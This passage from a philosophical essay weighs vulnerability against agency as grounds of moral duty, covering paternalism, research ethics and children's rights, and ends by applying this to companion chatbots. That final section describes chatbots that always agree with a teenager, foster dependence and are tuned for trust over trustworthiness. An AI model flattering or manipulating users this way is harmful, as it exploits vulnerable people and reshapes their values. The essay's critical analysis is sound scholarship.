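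The word "signal" understates what vulnerability does, though. A smoke alarm signals a fire but doesn't affect it. Suppose a toddler wanders into a lift just before the doors close, and the only other passenger is a stranger. He has to look after her because, for the moment, she depends on him alone. Once her father has her back, the stranger can go, although she needs an adult as much as before. Her vulnerability helps determine who has to protect her and how soon, but it doesn't explain why her safety matters.

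### Care or aggression

Tronto, reviewing the collection by Mackenzie and colleagues, recalls the philosopher Sara Ruddick's point that people respond to vulnerability sometimes with care and sometimes with aggression. When a new boy at school cries easily, one classmate may sit with him at lunch and another may hit him because he won't hit back. The philosopher Judith Butler similarly writes that having a body exposes people to violence and contempt as well as to generosity and love. Butler still concludes that this exposure obliges everyone to relieve suffering and to correct the inequalities that make it worse.

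Butler's position is consistent, because how people react to a fact doesn't settle what they have reason to do. The bully has a reason to leave the boy alone even if he feels only an urge to hit him. Ruddick's point is a bigger problem for Jonas, who thought that anyone who looks at a newborn can see that they ought to care for it. The bully has looked closely at the boy and seen an easy target. To explain his mistake, we have to add that pain is bad for the boy and that this ought to count with the bully.

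Philosophers also disagree about what makes it wrong to exploit someone's vulnerability. For Goodin, exploitation means taking unfair advantage. Allen Wood, as Mackenzie and colleagues summarise him, thinks the wrong lies in using another person's weakness for one's own gain, and in the humiliation this causes. Suppose a landlord rents a room at the normal price to a woman with nowhere else to go, and makes her plead for it every month. The price is fair, so Wood can explain more easily than Goodin what is wrong with this. Both would agree that she is vulnerable to the landlord, so their disagreement about how he wrongs her must rest on something other than her vulnerability.

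### Interests and needs

Goodin has a reply to the objection about facts and duties. He defines vulnerability as susceptibility to harm to one's interests, and as a consequentialist he already thinks that people ought to promote one another's interests. It follows that they have a duty to protect those interests from threats. But this duty rests mostly on the premise that interests matter, which seems to cover the baker too, since she has an interest in keeping her customers.

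In cases like hers, Goodin gives priority to people in dire need. He describes vital interests as "preconditions for whatever else we might desire to do or to be". Gewirth singled out freedom and well-being for a very similar reason, that people need them whatever their purposes are. If food and health matter because nobody can do much without them, an agency theorist could accept Goodin's whole argument. Goodin could answer that they matter because life goes badly without them, which is as true of a newborn as of an adult.

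An interest-based account can also include agency directly. People have interests in their own welfare, such as health and freedom from pain, and in running their lives by their own values, for instance by practising a religion or keeping a diary private. A man is then vulnerable to his wife's reading his diary even if he will never find out. On such an account, everyone has a claim to fair consideration of their interests, and especially vulnerable people are those whose claims others are more likely to overlook. This account covers more wrongs than one based on welfare alone, but it is a version of the signal view because the duty comes from the claim to fair consideration.

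Other philosophers start from needs. Rogers and colleagues agree with David Wiggins and Soran Reader that priority should go to vital needs, which people can't escape and which lead to serious harm or a stunted life if unmet. Vital needs go beyond food and shelter and vary with a person's situation. A deaf child, for example, may have a vital need for people who can sign.

Sarah Clark Miller, who combines care ethics with Kant, gives a more specific reason why needs oblige other people to act. She holds that people suffer harm to their agency when fundamental needs such as nutrition, attachment, education and social participation go unmet. This explains the need for education well, but it is less convincing for a man in the last days of a painful illness, who seems to need morphine even though it may leave him less able to act.

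### Fineman's descriptive theory

Fineman moves from what human beings are like to what a state should do, and the difficulty is in justifying that step. González Bellene, in *Vulnerabilidad, sujeto y arquitectura institucional*, observes that Fineman's criticism of liberalism is only descriptive. Fineman argues that nobody is the independent adult whom liberal law imagines. But a liberal can treat independence as a goal that law should help people reach through rights and schooling, and the fact that nobody fully reaches it doesn't refute that goal. González Bellene also asks why everyone's vulnerability should give institutions definite duties.

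Fineman can answer the complaint that her theory is vague by saying that it leaves each society to work out its own response to vulnerability. But this doesn't show that a state must respond at all. A government could accept everything she says about human bodies and still conclude that the weak must look after themselves. To rule this out, she needs a moral premise about what makes a state legitimate. Her premise, which is reasonable, is that a state that claims authority over people from birth to death owes them institutions suited to beings who are born helpless, fall ill and grow old.

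Another way to close the gap is to define vulnerability so that it already includes a moral expectation. According to the review essay *Thinking through vulnerability*, the philosopher Estelle Ferrarese defines it as susceptibility to a harmful event that also breaches what people are entitled to expect. By this definition, the boy is vulnerable to the bully, but the baker is not vulnerable to fair competition. The definition gives the right results, but only after someone has decided what each is entitled to expect, so it can't explain why they are entitled to it.

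### Whether care needs a further premise

Some care ethicists would reject the demand for an extra premise. In the same review of Mackenzie and colleagues, Tronto suggests that, for some feminist writers, vulnerability leads directly to responsibility, without anyone first having to acknowledge an obligation. A woman who sees a small child about to fall into a pond simply grabs him. Bernard Williams similarly thought that a man who can save his wife from drowning has "one thought too many" if he stops to consider whether morality permits him to save her first.

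This is a good description of how caring people act, but a reason can justify an action even if the person doesn't think of it at the time. Carers also have to think about reasons when needs compete. Suppose a mother has a toddler screaming for sweets and an older son lying quietly with a high fever. The toddler's distress is harder to ignore, but she goes to her son because she knows that his illness matters more. That judgement depends on a view of which harms are serious.

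The care ethicist has a better reply, which is that every justification stops somewhere. People's ability to choose how to live is also just a fact about them, and neither Gewirth nor Korsgaard clearly succeeded in deriving a duty to others from it. An agency theorist may have to assert, without further argument, that people's choices matter. If so, a care ethicist can equally well assert that a child's suffering matters, and hardly anyone would think her premise less secure.

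The gap between facts and duties therefore gives agency theorists no special advantage. A narrower objection to vulnerability remains. "Vulnerable" means open to harm, so identifying who is vulnerable requires some idea of what counts as harm, and working out what duties follow requires deciding which harms others should prevent. Many care ethicists could accept this, since they often describe their starting point as need.

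### Kantian duties to fragile beings

In Formosa's view, duties get their authority from the dignity of rational agency, while facts about vulnerability determine much of what those duties require. He starts from Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating rational capacities merely as a means. To apply it, we have to ask how people can lose or damage those capacities. People can't reason for long without food, sleep and a working brain, so the formula rules out starving oneself on principle or drinking oneself into a stupor.

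Kant tested this reasoning by imagining beings who could move from one body to another, as people move between countries. They would have no duty to look after any particular body. Formosa argues that, similarly, beings who came into existence with perfect reason would have no duty to improve it. Barbara Herman adds the case of angels, who are rational but never need help, and so don't belong to the human community of mutual aid. All these beings are at least as rational as people, but they lack the vulnerability that would give them the corresponding duty.

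The method is especially useful for thinking about children, whose reason develops only if adults care for them, set limits and teach them. It also applies to how people speak to one another. Kant observed that when others ridicule a person's errors as absurd, he will find it hard to keep respecting his own understanding. A teacher who laughs at a pupil's wrong answer may therefore make the pupil less willing to think for himself, as well as hurt his feelings.

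On this account, greater vulnerability doesn't usually create a new duty, but it can make an existing duty more demanding. A researcher has the same duty not to deceive Mary or Michael. But if Mary is easier to deceive, the researcher may have to give her a consent form in plain language and allow more time for questions.

Formosa can also explain how someone wrongs people through a deal that benefits them. He imagines that floods have cut off a town and the owner of its only food shop charges a thousand times the usual price. The customers would rather pay than starve, and nobody forces them to buy. Formosa argues that the owner still wrongs them, because he uses their need to dictate terms they can't reasonably refuse and so fails to treat them as equals. On this account, the owner's duty not to exploit the customers' hunger comes from their standing as agents.

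When the two grounds conflict, agency generally takes priority. Formosa requires a competent adult's actual consent to most of what others do to her, however vulnerable she is. If she can't consent, someone else may decide for her, but he admits that no single principle for such decisions follows directly from Kant's formula. He also assumes, without arguing for it here, that human beings who lack rational capacities have moral status.

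This leaves the view weakest where vulnerability is most obvious. Kant opposed cruelty to animals mainly because it dulls sympathy and so makes people treat one another worse. Few people would accept that as the reason to relieve the pain of a newborn who has only days to live. Because Formosa's account ultimately grounds duties in agency, he needs something else to explain why the newborn's pain matters.

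### Autonomy that depends on other people

Mackenzie reverses the emphasis by asking how people become autonomous. In a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination means having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices. Self-governance means having the skills to make choices that fit one's own values. Self-authorization means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life.

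A person can have some of these without the others. A woman who has left a controlling husband may have a flat, an income and sound judgement, and still feel that she needs permission to spend her own money. She may also make decisions confidently at work but hardly any at home. Mackenzie argues that a theory of autonomy must start from vulnerable, dependent people, because autonomy depends on other people's support. She thinks help should foster autonomy where possible, so a refuge that gave the woman a safe room but made all her decisions would have helped her only in part.

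Mackenzie's position is less clear when protecting someone conflicts with respecting their autonomy. With Rogers and colleagues, she says people should balance the obligations arising from vulnerability against those arising from autonomy, which implies that neither can be reduced to the other. They don't say how much weight each should have. They also accept that some illnesses leave patients powerless in ways nobody can remedy. Others still owe these patients care, so fostering autonomy can't be the whole reason for it.

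They value autonomy partly because it contributes to a flourishing life. If that were the only reason, the woman who was happier because her friend lied to her about a job would have little to complain about. But Mackenzie, in the collection she edited with colleagues, describes autonomy as both a capacity and a status that others must recognise. On that view, the woman does have a complaint, and agency has an authority that doesn't come from her vulnerability.

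In *Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice*, the philosophers Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth (2005) argue that autonomy depends on recognition. To govern their own lives, they say, people need self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem, which they acquire through close relationships, equal legal rights and a society that values what they do. A man whose parents dismissed all his feelings as silly may find it hard to tell what he wants, even if nobody now interferes with him.

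In a later essay, summarised on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, Anderson describes autonomy as the skills of deliberating, carrying out decisions, interpreting oneself and thinking critically, which people learn and use in social practices. He concludes that vulnerability often reduces autonomy but is also closely connected to it. For example, a pupil learns to defend an opinion by expressing it to people who might laugh at it.

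This helps with some conflicts between protection and autonomy. The teacher could protect the pupil by never asking what he thinks, but then he would get no practice at having an opinion. She would do better to ask him and stop the others from jeering. Recognition explains less about harms that don't change how a person sees himself. A man with a broken leg has a claim to treatment whether or not the fracture affects his self-respect.

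Kavanagh uses recognition to supply the premise that seems to be missing between vulnerability and duty. A person understands herself as a self only because others see her as one, and they depend on her in the same way. Kavanagh argues that if she values her own identity, consistency requires her to respond adequately to their vulnerability. This resembles Korsgaard's argument about valuing one's own humanity and has a similar weakness. A person can need recognition from others without caring what they need in return, as a vain man may with his admirers.

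### Capabilities

Amartya Sen's capability approach focuses on what people are really able to do and be. Sen compares someone who is starving with someone who is fasting, who also goes without food but could eat. The approach therefore treats hunger as serious but distinguishes a lack of food from a decision not to eat. It also accounts for differences in vulnerability, because people need different amounts of help to have the same opportunity. A wheelchair user, for example, needs more help than most people to get around a city full of steps.

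Sen distinguishes a person's agency from her well-being. A doctor who volunteers in an epidemic may lower her well-being by pursuing something she values more, and Sen thinks both facts matter when we assess how she is doing. When agency and well-being conflict, his approach describes what is at stake but gives no general rule for choosing between them.

Nussbaum goes further. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and argues that a just society must secure a minimum of each for everyone. Her theory includes need and dependency from the start. Mackenzie and colleagues recount her criticism that social contract theories, by assuming citizens are "free, equal and independent", leave out people with cognitive impairments and provide no basis for treating animals decently. On her view, a woman who can't plan her life still has a claim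 to health, affection and play.

Nussbaum mostly protects opportunities for competent adults and lets them decide whether to use them, so they may fast or refuse company. With children, she often requires the activity itself. A girl must go to school even if she would rather not, because otherwise she won't have the relevant capabilities as an adult. Agency therefore has a large role, but it doesn't explain her entire list.

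Nussbaum also denies that more of one capability makes up for falling below the minimum in another. If a poor country can't afford both pain relief for dying patients and secondary schools, she would say it fails some of its citizens whichever it chooses. That seems true, but it leaves open which one to fund. Nussbaum's view comes closest of these joint views to giving each ground its own weight. She connects both grounds to duties through a judgement about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she hopes people with different religions and philosophies can share that judgement.

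One can also give up looking for a single ground. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes a morality of humanity, which is concerned with welfare, and a morality of respect, which limits what others may do to rational agents because they have the authority to direct their own lives, even unwisely. Many animals are plausibly protected only by the morality of humanity. Mogensen asks whether some beings could be protected only by the morality of respect.

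Herman's angels might be an example of beings that can be wronged without being harmed. Nobody could injure or benefit an angel, but lying to one to get its cooperation would arguably still wrong it. A newborn with only days to live has no decisions for others to respect, but she can be in pain. Most adults can claim both respect for their decisions and relief from pain, and sometimes a doctor can satisfy one claim only by refusing the other.

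## When protection may override what a person wants

Suppose a seventy-year-old man with a weak heart swims in the sea every winter morning. His doctor has warned him that the cold could kill him. He understands the risk and thinks it worth taking, but his sister wants to hide his car keys to stop him. If she has a reason to protect him because he could come to harm, she still has that reason even though he wants to swim. Critics therefore argue that basing protection on vulnerability permits paternalism, since the easier someone is to harm, the stronger the case for overruling him.

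A vulnerability theorist can reply that overruling him would harm him too. He would lose the best hour of his day and might stop trusting his sister, so she should probably leave the keys alone. This reply covers most ordinary cases, but it treats his decision as one consideration among several, so a weaker heart or a colder sea could justify overruling him. An agency theorist thinks the decision is his however the harms compare. The two families of theory disagree here, and most people would probably side with the swimmer.

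Agency theorists are accused of the opposite, abandoning people whose choices are not yet, or no longer, fully their own. If a man with advanced dementia sets out for work on a winter night in his slippers, twenty years after he retired, it would be cruel to respect that decision. The usual answer goes back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that anyone may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg called this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides a choice made freely and with knowledge of the facts, like the swimmer's.

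Soft paternalism allows the retired man's daughter to turn him back at the door, but it doesn't explain what she owes him afterwards. Anca Gheaus gives part of the answer in *Children's human rights*, where she holds that when people can't consent, others may control them only for their own sake. The daughter may lock the door to stop her father from freezing, but she may not move him to a cheaper home to protect her inheritance. This is a good reply to the charge of abandonment. To apply it, though, the daughter has to know what is good for her father, and much of that concerns his comfort and safety, which is where a vulnerability theorist would start.

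Someone also has to judge whether a choice is the person's own. If the sister could get the swimmer declared confused, she could overrule him and call it soft paternalism.

### Labels and layers

Research ethics committees have to make such judgements about people they never meet, and they long relied on growing lists of vulnerable groups. In 2008 Samia Hurst collected the groups named in international guidelines, and her table included pregnant women, elderly people, nomads, refugees, the unemployed and healthy volunteers.

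Carol Levine, Ruth Faden, Christine Grady and colleagues argued in 2004 that these categories are both too broad and too narrow. According to *Vulnerability to influence*, a commentary on their paper, the categories are too broad because they stereotype whole groups and could eventually include everyone. They are too narrow because a committee that looks only at the group may overlook features of the study that could harm anybody in it. The commentary compares the label "vulnerable" to old laws that made it a crime to be a vagrant, whatever the person had done. In an interview for *Group questions value of vulnerability designation*, Levine still supported keeping the special rules for children, and asked committees also to consider how each study might make particular people vulnerable.

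*Vulnerability: Too Vague and Too Broad?* (Schroeder and Gefenas, 2009) tries to keep the concept useful by defining it more narrowly. On its definition, a person is vulnerable if she is likely to suffer an identifiable harm and largely lacks the ability or means to protect herself from it. Both conditions are necessary. People who stay in Cologne aren't vulnerable to malaria because they won't be exposed to it, and a traveller who can afford antimalarial pills isn't vulnerable because she can protect herself. Unemployed people in Zimbabwe might join a risky study to get a health check or a meal, whereas those in Sweden can rely on a welfare system.

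Whether paternalism is justified depends partly on whether a person lacks ability or means. A small child can't weigh up whether to join a drug trial, so someone else must decide for her. A destitute adult can weigh it up, but she may have no other way to see a doctor. She needs a clinic, and a committee that decided on her behalf would be treating her poverty as an inability to decide.

Schroeder and Gefenas also show that a person's vulnerability depends on the study. They list four signs of likely harm in research: a poor balance of risk and benefit, loss of privacy, invalid consent, and no access to what the research produces. Suppose healthy British volunteers test a new HIV vaccine, while Kenyan sex workers let researchers use blood samples already taken for health checks. Each group faces two of the four problems. If the groups swapped studies, the sex workers would face three and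 the volunteers only one, a difference that a committee would miss if it considered only who was taking part.

Florencia Luna, an Argentine bioethicist, would stop labelling people as vulnerable altogether. In *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), an episode of the Just Emergencies podcast, she says that being a woman doesn't make anyone vulnerable, but that a woman in Argentina with an unwanted pregnancy she couldn't legally end had acquired a layer of vulnerability. Argentina changed its abortion law in December 2020, soon after Luna recorded the interview, so a woman there could then lose that layer even if nothing else about her situation changed.

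Luna thinks of layers of vulnerability as dispositions, which cause harm only when something triggers them. Nurses in the coronavirus pandemic were educated and employed, but a shortage of masks could trigger a serious vulnerability. Some layers also cascade, meaning they lead to others. Luna would have policymakers identify the layers, look for triggers and cascades, and deal first with the layers that are most harmful and most likely to cause harm. She would also have them avoid making any layer worse, remove or reduce layers where possible, and give people the power to do this themselves.

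This method makes paternalism less tempting because it directs attention to the missing masks rather than the nurses' judgement. It is also slow, which Luna accepts, saying that people like tidy classifications but still have to think through each situation. A committee can do that for a single study, but a legislature writing a rule for millions of people can't, and will probably keep using categories such as age.

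The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully describes another way labels lead to paternalism. People notice someone is weak in one area and assume she is weak in all. For example, a waiter sees a woman using a wheelchair and asks her husband what she would like to eat. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes the same mistake in psychiatry, where others may treat patients with the label as unable to make any decisions.

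The mistake can be harmful even when everyone means well. According to the review *Vulnerability in research ethics*, early guidelines kept many vulnerable people out of clinical trials, which left these groups without options for care. *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) traces how doctors' main international code for research was revised in response. The code listed five vulnerable groups in 2000 and none in 2013. Since October 2024 it has referred to people in a "situation of more vulnerability", and researchers must weigh the harm of excluding them against the harm of including them. So the charge of paternalism is stronger against labelling groups as vulnerable than against the idea of vulnerability itself, which ethicists have refined without giving it up.

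### The right to an open future

Adults need a reason to overrule the swimmer, but when a four-year-old wants to play on the beach alone, most people think adults need a reason not to intervene. Gheaus attributes this both to children's immature minds and bodies and to their being new to the world. To separate the two, she imagines people who come into existence fully grown and fully rational. They would still need protection from their own decisions for a while, because they would know nothing about the world and wouldn't have had time to work out what they valued.

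Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) is the best-known account of what limits this power over children. According to Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg thought some rights belong to both adults and children, such as the right not to be assaulted, and others belong only to adults, such as the right to practise a religion of one's choice. He thought children also have rights of their own. Some are to things they depend on adults for, such as food and shelter. He called the rest "rights-in-trust", adult freedoms that others must save for the child until she can use them. For example, a two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so.

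Feinberg discussed a 1972 Supreme Court case about Amish schooling. As *The Accommodation Regime* recounts, Wisconsin required children to attend school until at least sixteen. The Old Order Amish, who live apart from general society, wanted to take their children out after the eighth grade because they thought high school was contrary to their faith. The Court decided in favour of the Amish. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, pointed out that an Amish child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. On Feinberg's view, the missing years of school matter because they may close off such lives before the child is old enough to choose among them.

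The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, asks what exactly the Amish child lacks. The child will presumably live by values she accepts, since her parents will have succeeded only if she follows the Amish way of her own accord, and no one will lock her in. She may lack schooling, knowledge of other ways of life, or any wish to leave, but it's not obvious that she has a right to all three.

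The standard objection to Feinberg is that every upbringing closes some futures. A boy who grows up in a suburb and goes to university is very unlikely to become an Amish farmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives the example of a child with great musical talent. Intensive training may make other careers impossible, but without it he will probably never be a soloist. His parents can't avoid closing one of these futures.

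Feinberg sometimes described a child's right to an open future as a right to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, argues that this can't be right. He imagines a mother, Shamina, who takes a better job in another city. Her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. He will have fewer options as an adult, yet she doesn't seem to have violated his rights. If the right requires only a reasonable range of options, it is plausible, but then parents need some other way to tell which options matter. Millum concludes that the right itself adds nothing, and that the sound claims people make in its name already follow from children's interests or from other rights.

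He also questions whether a baby's future autonomy gives us duties to her now. If a man lends you his pen today, you may use it even if he would have refused tomorrow, because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what he decides now, and a baby hasn't decided anything. The example of the baby's legs doesn't support the argument either, since cutting them off would be a terrible assault even if she were never going to walk.

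Millum seems right that the phrase doesn't settle how many options parents should provide, but it is still useful as a warning about timing. Gheaus holds that children have a weighty claim against irreversible decisions about their bodies when the decision could wait without harming them. That claim gives parents some guidance without requiring them to count options, since they can ask whether a decision can be undone and whether it has to be made now. Shamina's son can take up an instrument later, though he will find it harder, whereas a child whose parents had her sterilised could never regain the choice to bear children.

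### Evolving capacities

Article 5 of the 1989 United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect parents' responsibility to guide a child in using her rights, in a manner consistent with her "evolving capacities". The child holds these rights from the start, but her parents' guidance should shrink as she becomes able to manage more for herself.

In medical care, for example, a girl's right to care stays the same as she grows up, but her part in using it grows. When she is four, her parents choose the doctor and answer the questions. At ten, she can describe the pain herself, and the doctor should explain the treatment to her. At fifteen, she may want to see the doctor alone, and her parents need a better reason to insist on coming than they did before.

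Article 12 gives any child who can form her own views a right to express them in matters that affect her, and adults must give those views weight according to her age and maturity. Gheaus notes that it is unclear how this fits with adults' power to overrule her. On the most natural reading, they may overrule her but must listen first, and they need stronger reasons as she gets older.

Different decisions also require different abilities. A child can choose her clothes long before she can judge a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that children should acquire rights in stages, and that the stages should be consistent. For example, a country shouldn't let a young person risk death in the army while denying her the right to refuse medical treatment. Testing each child's abilities would be expensive, and examiners might be biased or corrupt. Most laws therefore use age instead,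 including those on alcohol and increasingly those on chatbots, even though age limits exclude some capable fifteen-year-olds.

### Herring and Gheaus on children's rights

*Vulnerability and Children's Rights* (Herring, 2022) extends Fineman's criticism of the idea that adults are independent to children's rights. One side in the legal debate wants to protect children because they are vulnerable, and the other wants to free them because they are more capable than people think. Herring replies that adults are much less capable than people think. For example, nobody can reach the second floor of a building without help such as stairs or a lift, but we think of only the lift as an accommodation. If everyone is vulnerable and dependent, he argues, there is no reason for children and adults to have different rights.

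Herring starts from vulnerability but sharply criticizes how people apply it to children. He observes that public debate concentrates on strangers, when children are far more likely to be abused by someone they know, and that poverty and pollution harm many more. He also points out that if adults regard obedience as a sign of maturity, they will take a child's disagreement as proof that she is immature. He wants to break the link between vulnerability and inferiority, and thinks dependence is often good for people because it leads them to trust and help one another.

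The obvious difficulty is that a five-year-old shouldn't marry and her mother doesn't need to go to school. One could answer this by stating the rights more generally, so that everyone has a right to learn what they need and to make decisions with as much help as they need. This would look much like Article 5 for children, but it is more worrying for adults. The law now presumes that the winter swimmer can make his own decisions unless his sister proves otherwise. Herring wants the law to emphasise relationships and care rather than independence and liberty, and a court that did so might be quicker to agree with his sister.

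Gheaus keeps the distinction between adults and children and bases much of it on autonomy. She gives children ordinary rights to well-being, including one that competent adults lack, the right to have someone in charge of them. She also gives them what she calls agency rights, which are rights to what they need to become autonomous and to respect for the autonomy they already have. An adult who could reason with a child should therefore not trick or drag her instead. Gheaus's rule that people may be controlled only for their own sake applies to parents too, so a father may not enrol his daughter in a religion to promote the religion.

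The two accounts seem to differ on who should raise a baby. Suppose her birth parents are kind and competent, but another couple would do slightly better. Gheaus holds that custody should go to whoever would be the best parent among those willing, and that an adult's wish to raise the child can at most break a tie. She acknowledges that this contradicts the current consensus among philosophers. Herring's concern for relationships seems to favour the birth parents, at least once they have begun to care for the baby, and most people would probably agree. Gheaus's rule is more attractive when a parent is using a child. A father who makes his son train for the tennis career he never had himself owes the boy the same kind of justification that the coach owes the gymnast, however close father and son are.

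### When to give a child more freedom

As children become more capable, they meet dangers they were previously too helpless to reach. A nine-year-old, unlike a baby, can ride a bicycle into traffic. The freedom to ride makes her more vulnerable this year, but she also learns to judge the speed of a car, and if she practises on quiet streets, she will be less vulnerable at fifteen than a girl who has never ridden.

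This gives someone who starts from vulnerability a reason to let children take risks. Parents who forbid every risk until their child turns eighteen only postpone the danger to an age when debts are larger and parents can no longer step in. It is also a reason to give children privacy. A father who reads all his daughter's messages will find out sooner if someone threatens her, but she will get little practice at ending a quarrel or refusing a request on her own.

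People disagree about how early children should start practicing making their own decisions. Child liberationists, who want children to have the rights of adults, argue that children remain incapable of making decisions because they are kept from making them. The philosopher Laura Purdy replies that adults need certain character traits to pursue their goals, and that children acquire these traits only if adults control and discipline them. Both could be right about different freedoms. For example, a child learns to handle money by wasting some of it, but she may not learn to get enough sleep by staying up as late as she likes.

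The harm a mistake could do is often a better guide than a child's age to whether parents should overrule the child. Parents can let a child choose early when a bad choice would do little harm and they are nearby to help, as with a haircut or a week's pocket money. A tattoo is permanent but can wait, so they have good reason to refuse it at twelve. Decisions are hard when they are permanent and can't wait. If a fourteen-year-old needs an operation this month, the adults have to judge how well she understands the decision and give her opinion weight accordingly.

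Practice can't justify every freedom, however. Suppose a dying sixteen-year-old wants to go home and stop a painful treatment that would give her two more months. Like the dying seven-year-old who wanted to read, she has a claim that doesn't depend on her becoming an adult. A vulnerability theorist can point to the pain of the treatment and the distress of being overruled. An agency theorist can add that she already understands what she is giving up, and that her doctors should respect this even if she is too polite to show her distress.

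## What a vulnerability grounding asks of AI design

A doctor treating a dying sixteen-year-old knows her and has to answer to her family. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of teenagers knows far less about each of them, but may affect some of them for years. If vulnerability is the ground of moral protection, the company has at least two duties.

A vulnerability grounding asks those who build and run AI systems to accept responsibility in proportion to their power. When a thirteen-year-old confides in a chatbot at midnight, the company that runs it decides what it remembers, how it responds to distress and whether it will still exist next month. Her parents are asleep and can't see the conversation. By Goodin's principle, the company bears most of the responsibility for that conversation, with smaller shares for the firm that trained the underlying model and for any school that gave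 her the chatbot. *Situating Vulnerability* describes such obligations as owed by the system itself, but a chatbot can't hold a duty because it can't answer for breaking one.

Her consent doesn't release the company from its obligations to her. She is just as exposed after clicking "I agree" as before, like the surgical patient who has signed away every claim to careful treatment. *Specifying a Fourth Integrity*, a paper on European consumer law, adds that a child can't meaningfully consent to a design that shapes the faculties she would use to consent. Her parents' consent brings in an adult's judgement, but it doesn't reduce the company's power over her either.

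The company also must not make users dependent on its product. Suppose a nervous boy asks a chatbot for reassurance before every test. He feels calmer each time, but finds it increasingly hard to sit a test without asking. If the company earns more when he returns, it profits from a need it helped to produce. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement.

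A vulnerability grounding has to allow some kinds of dependence. A child learning to read depends on her tutor, and if the tutor is good, she will need it less as she learns. A child who can't speak may need a communication device all her life, and there is nothing wrong with that, but her access must be secure, so that the manufacturer can't withdraw the device whenever it likes.

### Digital vulnerability

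European consumer lawyers have explained how companies acquire this kind of power. EU law judges most selling practices by their effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and careful. It makes an exception for groups whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them easier to mislead. Helberger, Sax and colleagues argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022) that almost everyone belongs in the exception when online. They call this condition digital vulnerability, a universal state of defencelessness caused by automated selling, the collection of personal data and the design of online marketplaces.

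One example from Helberger and colleagues is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around to find and hatch virtual creatures. Its developer, Niantic, records how people move and play. It can change which creatures hatch from which eggs, see how this affects sales of the incubators that players need for hatching, and then discount incubators during an event built around a popular creature. Players had no weakness for incubators before they played the game. Helberger and colleagues conclude that digital markets create vulnerabilities as well as finding them.

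They also argue that the seller's power grows as the relationship lasts, because the seller learns more about the customer and the customer finds it harder to leave. This argument fits companion chatbots even better than shops. A girl who has told a chatbot her secrets for a year can't easily start again with another. She probably trusts it by then, but a company can test for features that increase users' trust without making the product more trustworthy.

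A company that keeps a profile of what persuades each customer makes all its customers potentially vulnerable to manipulation, even if it never uses the profiles. Some customers could resist manipulation better than others.

*Digital Vulnerability for All* (Infantino and Crea, 2025) proposes that private law presume everyone is vulnerable online, and members of protected groups more so. A company's duties would grow with its power, its knowledge and its ability to prevent harm, much as Goodin proposed. Ordinary users would have duties too, because they can hurt each other. Even physically strong people are vulnerable online, as when the boxer Imane Khelif received widespread abuse while winning a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics.

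Infantino and Crea answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that anyone could rebut the presumption of vulnerability with proof that they, or the person they dealt with, were not vulnerable. This reply works for an adult who wants others to treat her as fully informed. It is less attractive when the company supplies the proof, because the company would first have to learn a great deal about her.

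The idea also needs some adjustment for children. Helberger and colleagues adopt Joel Anderson's definition, on which a person is vulnerable to the extent that she can't prevent events that would undermine what she considers important. The European consumer organisation BEUC, quoted on the blog Transformative Private Law, describes vulnerability as susceptibility to "distortion of decision-making". Both definitions suit an adult who meant to save money but spent it. But a thirteen-year-old is still working out what is important to her. If a chatbot always agrees with her, she may come to think that a friend who disagrees doesn't care about her. The chatbot has then changed her values more than it has frustrated them, and a definition that treats her present values as fixed won't cover that harm.

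Lawmakers have adopted only part of this thinking. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November and not yet law, would protect all consumers against manipulative design, but its explanatory memorandum still refers to vulnerable consumers as a particular class. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal leaves users too much of the work of protecting themselves. This objection is serious for children, who are unlikely to look for a protective setting they don't know they need.

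### From groups to situations

Even if every user is vulnerable, designers still have to decide how a chatbot should reply to a particular person. In October 2026, Hanhui Xu and colleagues proposed a method for deciding this in *Situating Vulnerability*. They focus on systems that talk about their own feelings, mirror the user's, remember earlier conversations and present what they do as care. The same warm sentence from such a system might console one user, trap another in an unhealthy attachment and reinforce a third's delusion.

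Companies could respond by restricting chatbots for everyone, for example by making them refuse to discuss self-harm or medical problems, or drop sympathetic phrases. Xu and colleagues object that this would take support away from isolated people who benefit from it. Such restrictions also target single replies, while the damage usually builds up over many exchanges. A chatbot that says "I understand, and I am here" and one that coolly lists some options can do the same harm if both are available without limit. They add that users who lose a warm chatbot will move to less regulated ones. That is plausible, but they offer little evidence, and a restriction that drove a few determined teenagers elsewhere might still protect many others.

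Companies could instead restrict particular groups, such as minors, older people and people with psychiatric diagnoses. Xu and colleagues draw on the criticism of labels in research ethics and show how the problem gets worse when software applies the rules. They imagine a user who is seventy-eight, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Three sets of rules might apply, and the system will probably use either the strictest set or the first one it matches. A company that sorts users only at sign-up will also miss a man who was fine when he joined but later lost his job.

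They would have designers look instead for a vulnerability situation, which has four elements. For the thirteen-year-old, they might be as follows:

- her condition: she hasn't slept and has just quarrelled with her best friend
- the content: she asks the chatbot whether it is the only one who understands her
- the pattern of the relationship: she has asked this every night for a week and no longer mentions other people
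- the setting: the chatbot has a permanent memory and is always available, no adult is supervising, and the company earns more the longer she stays

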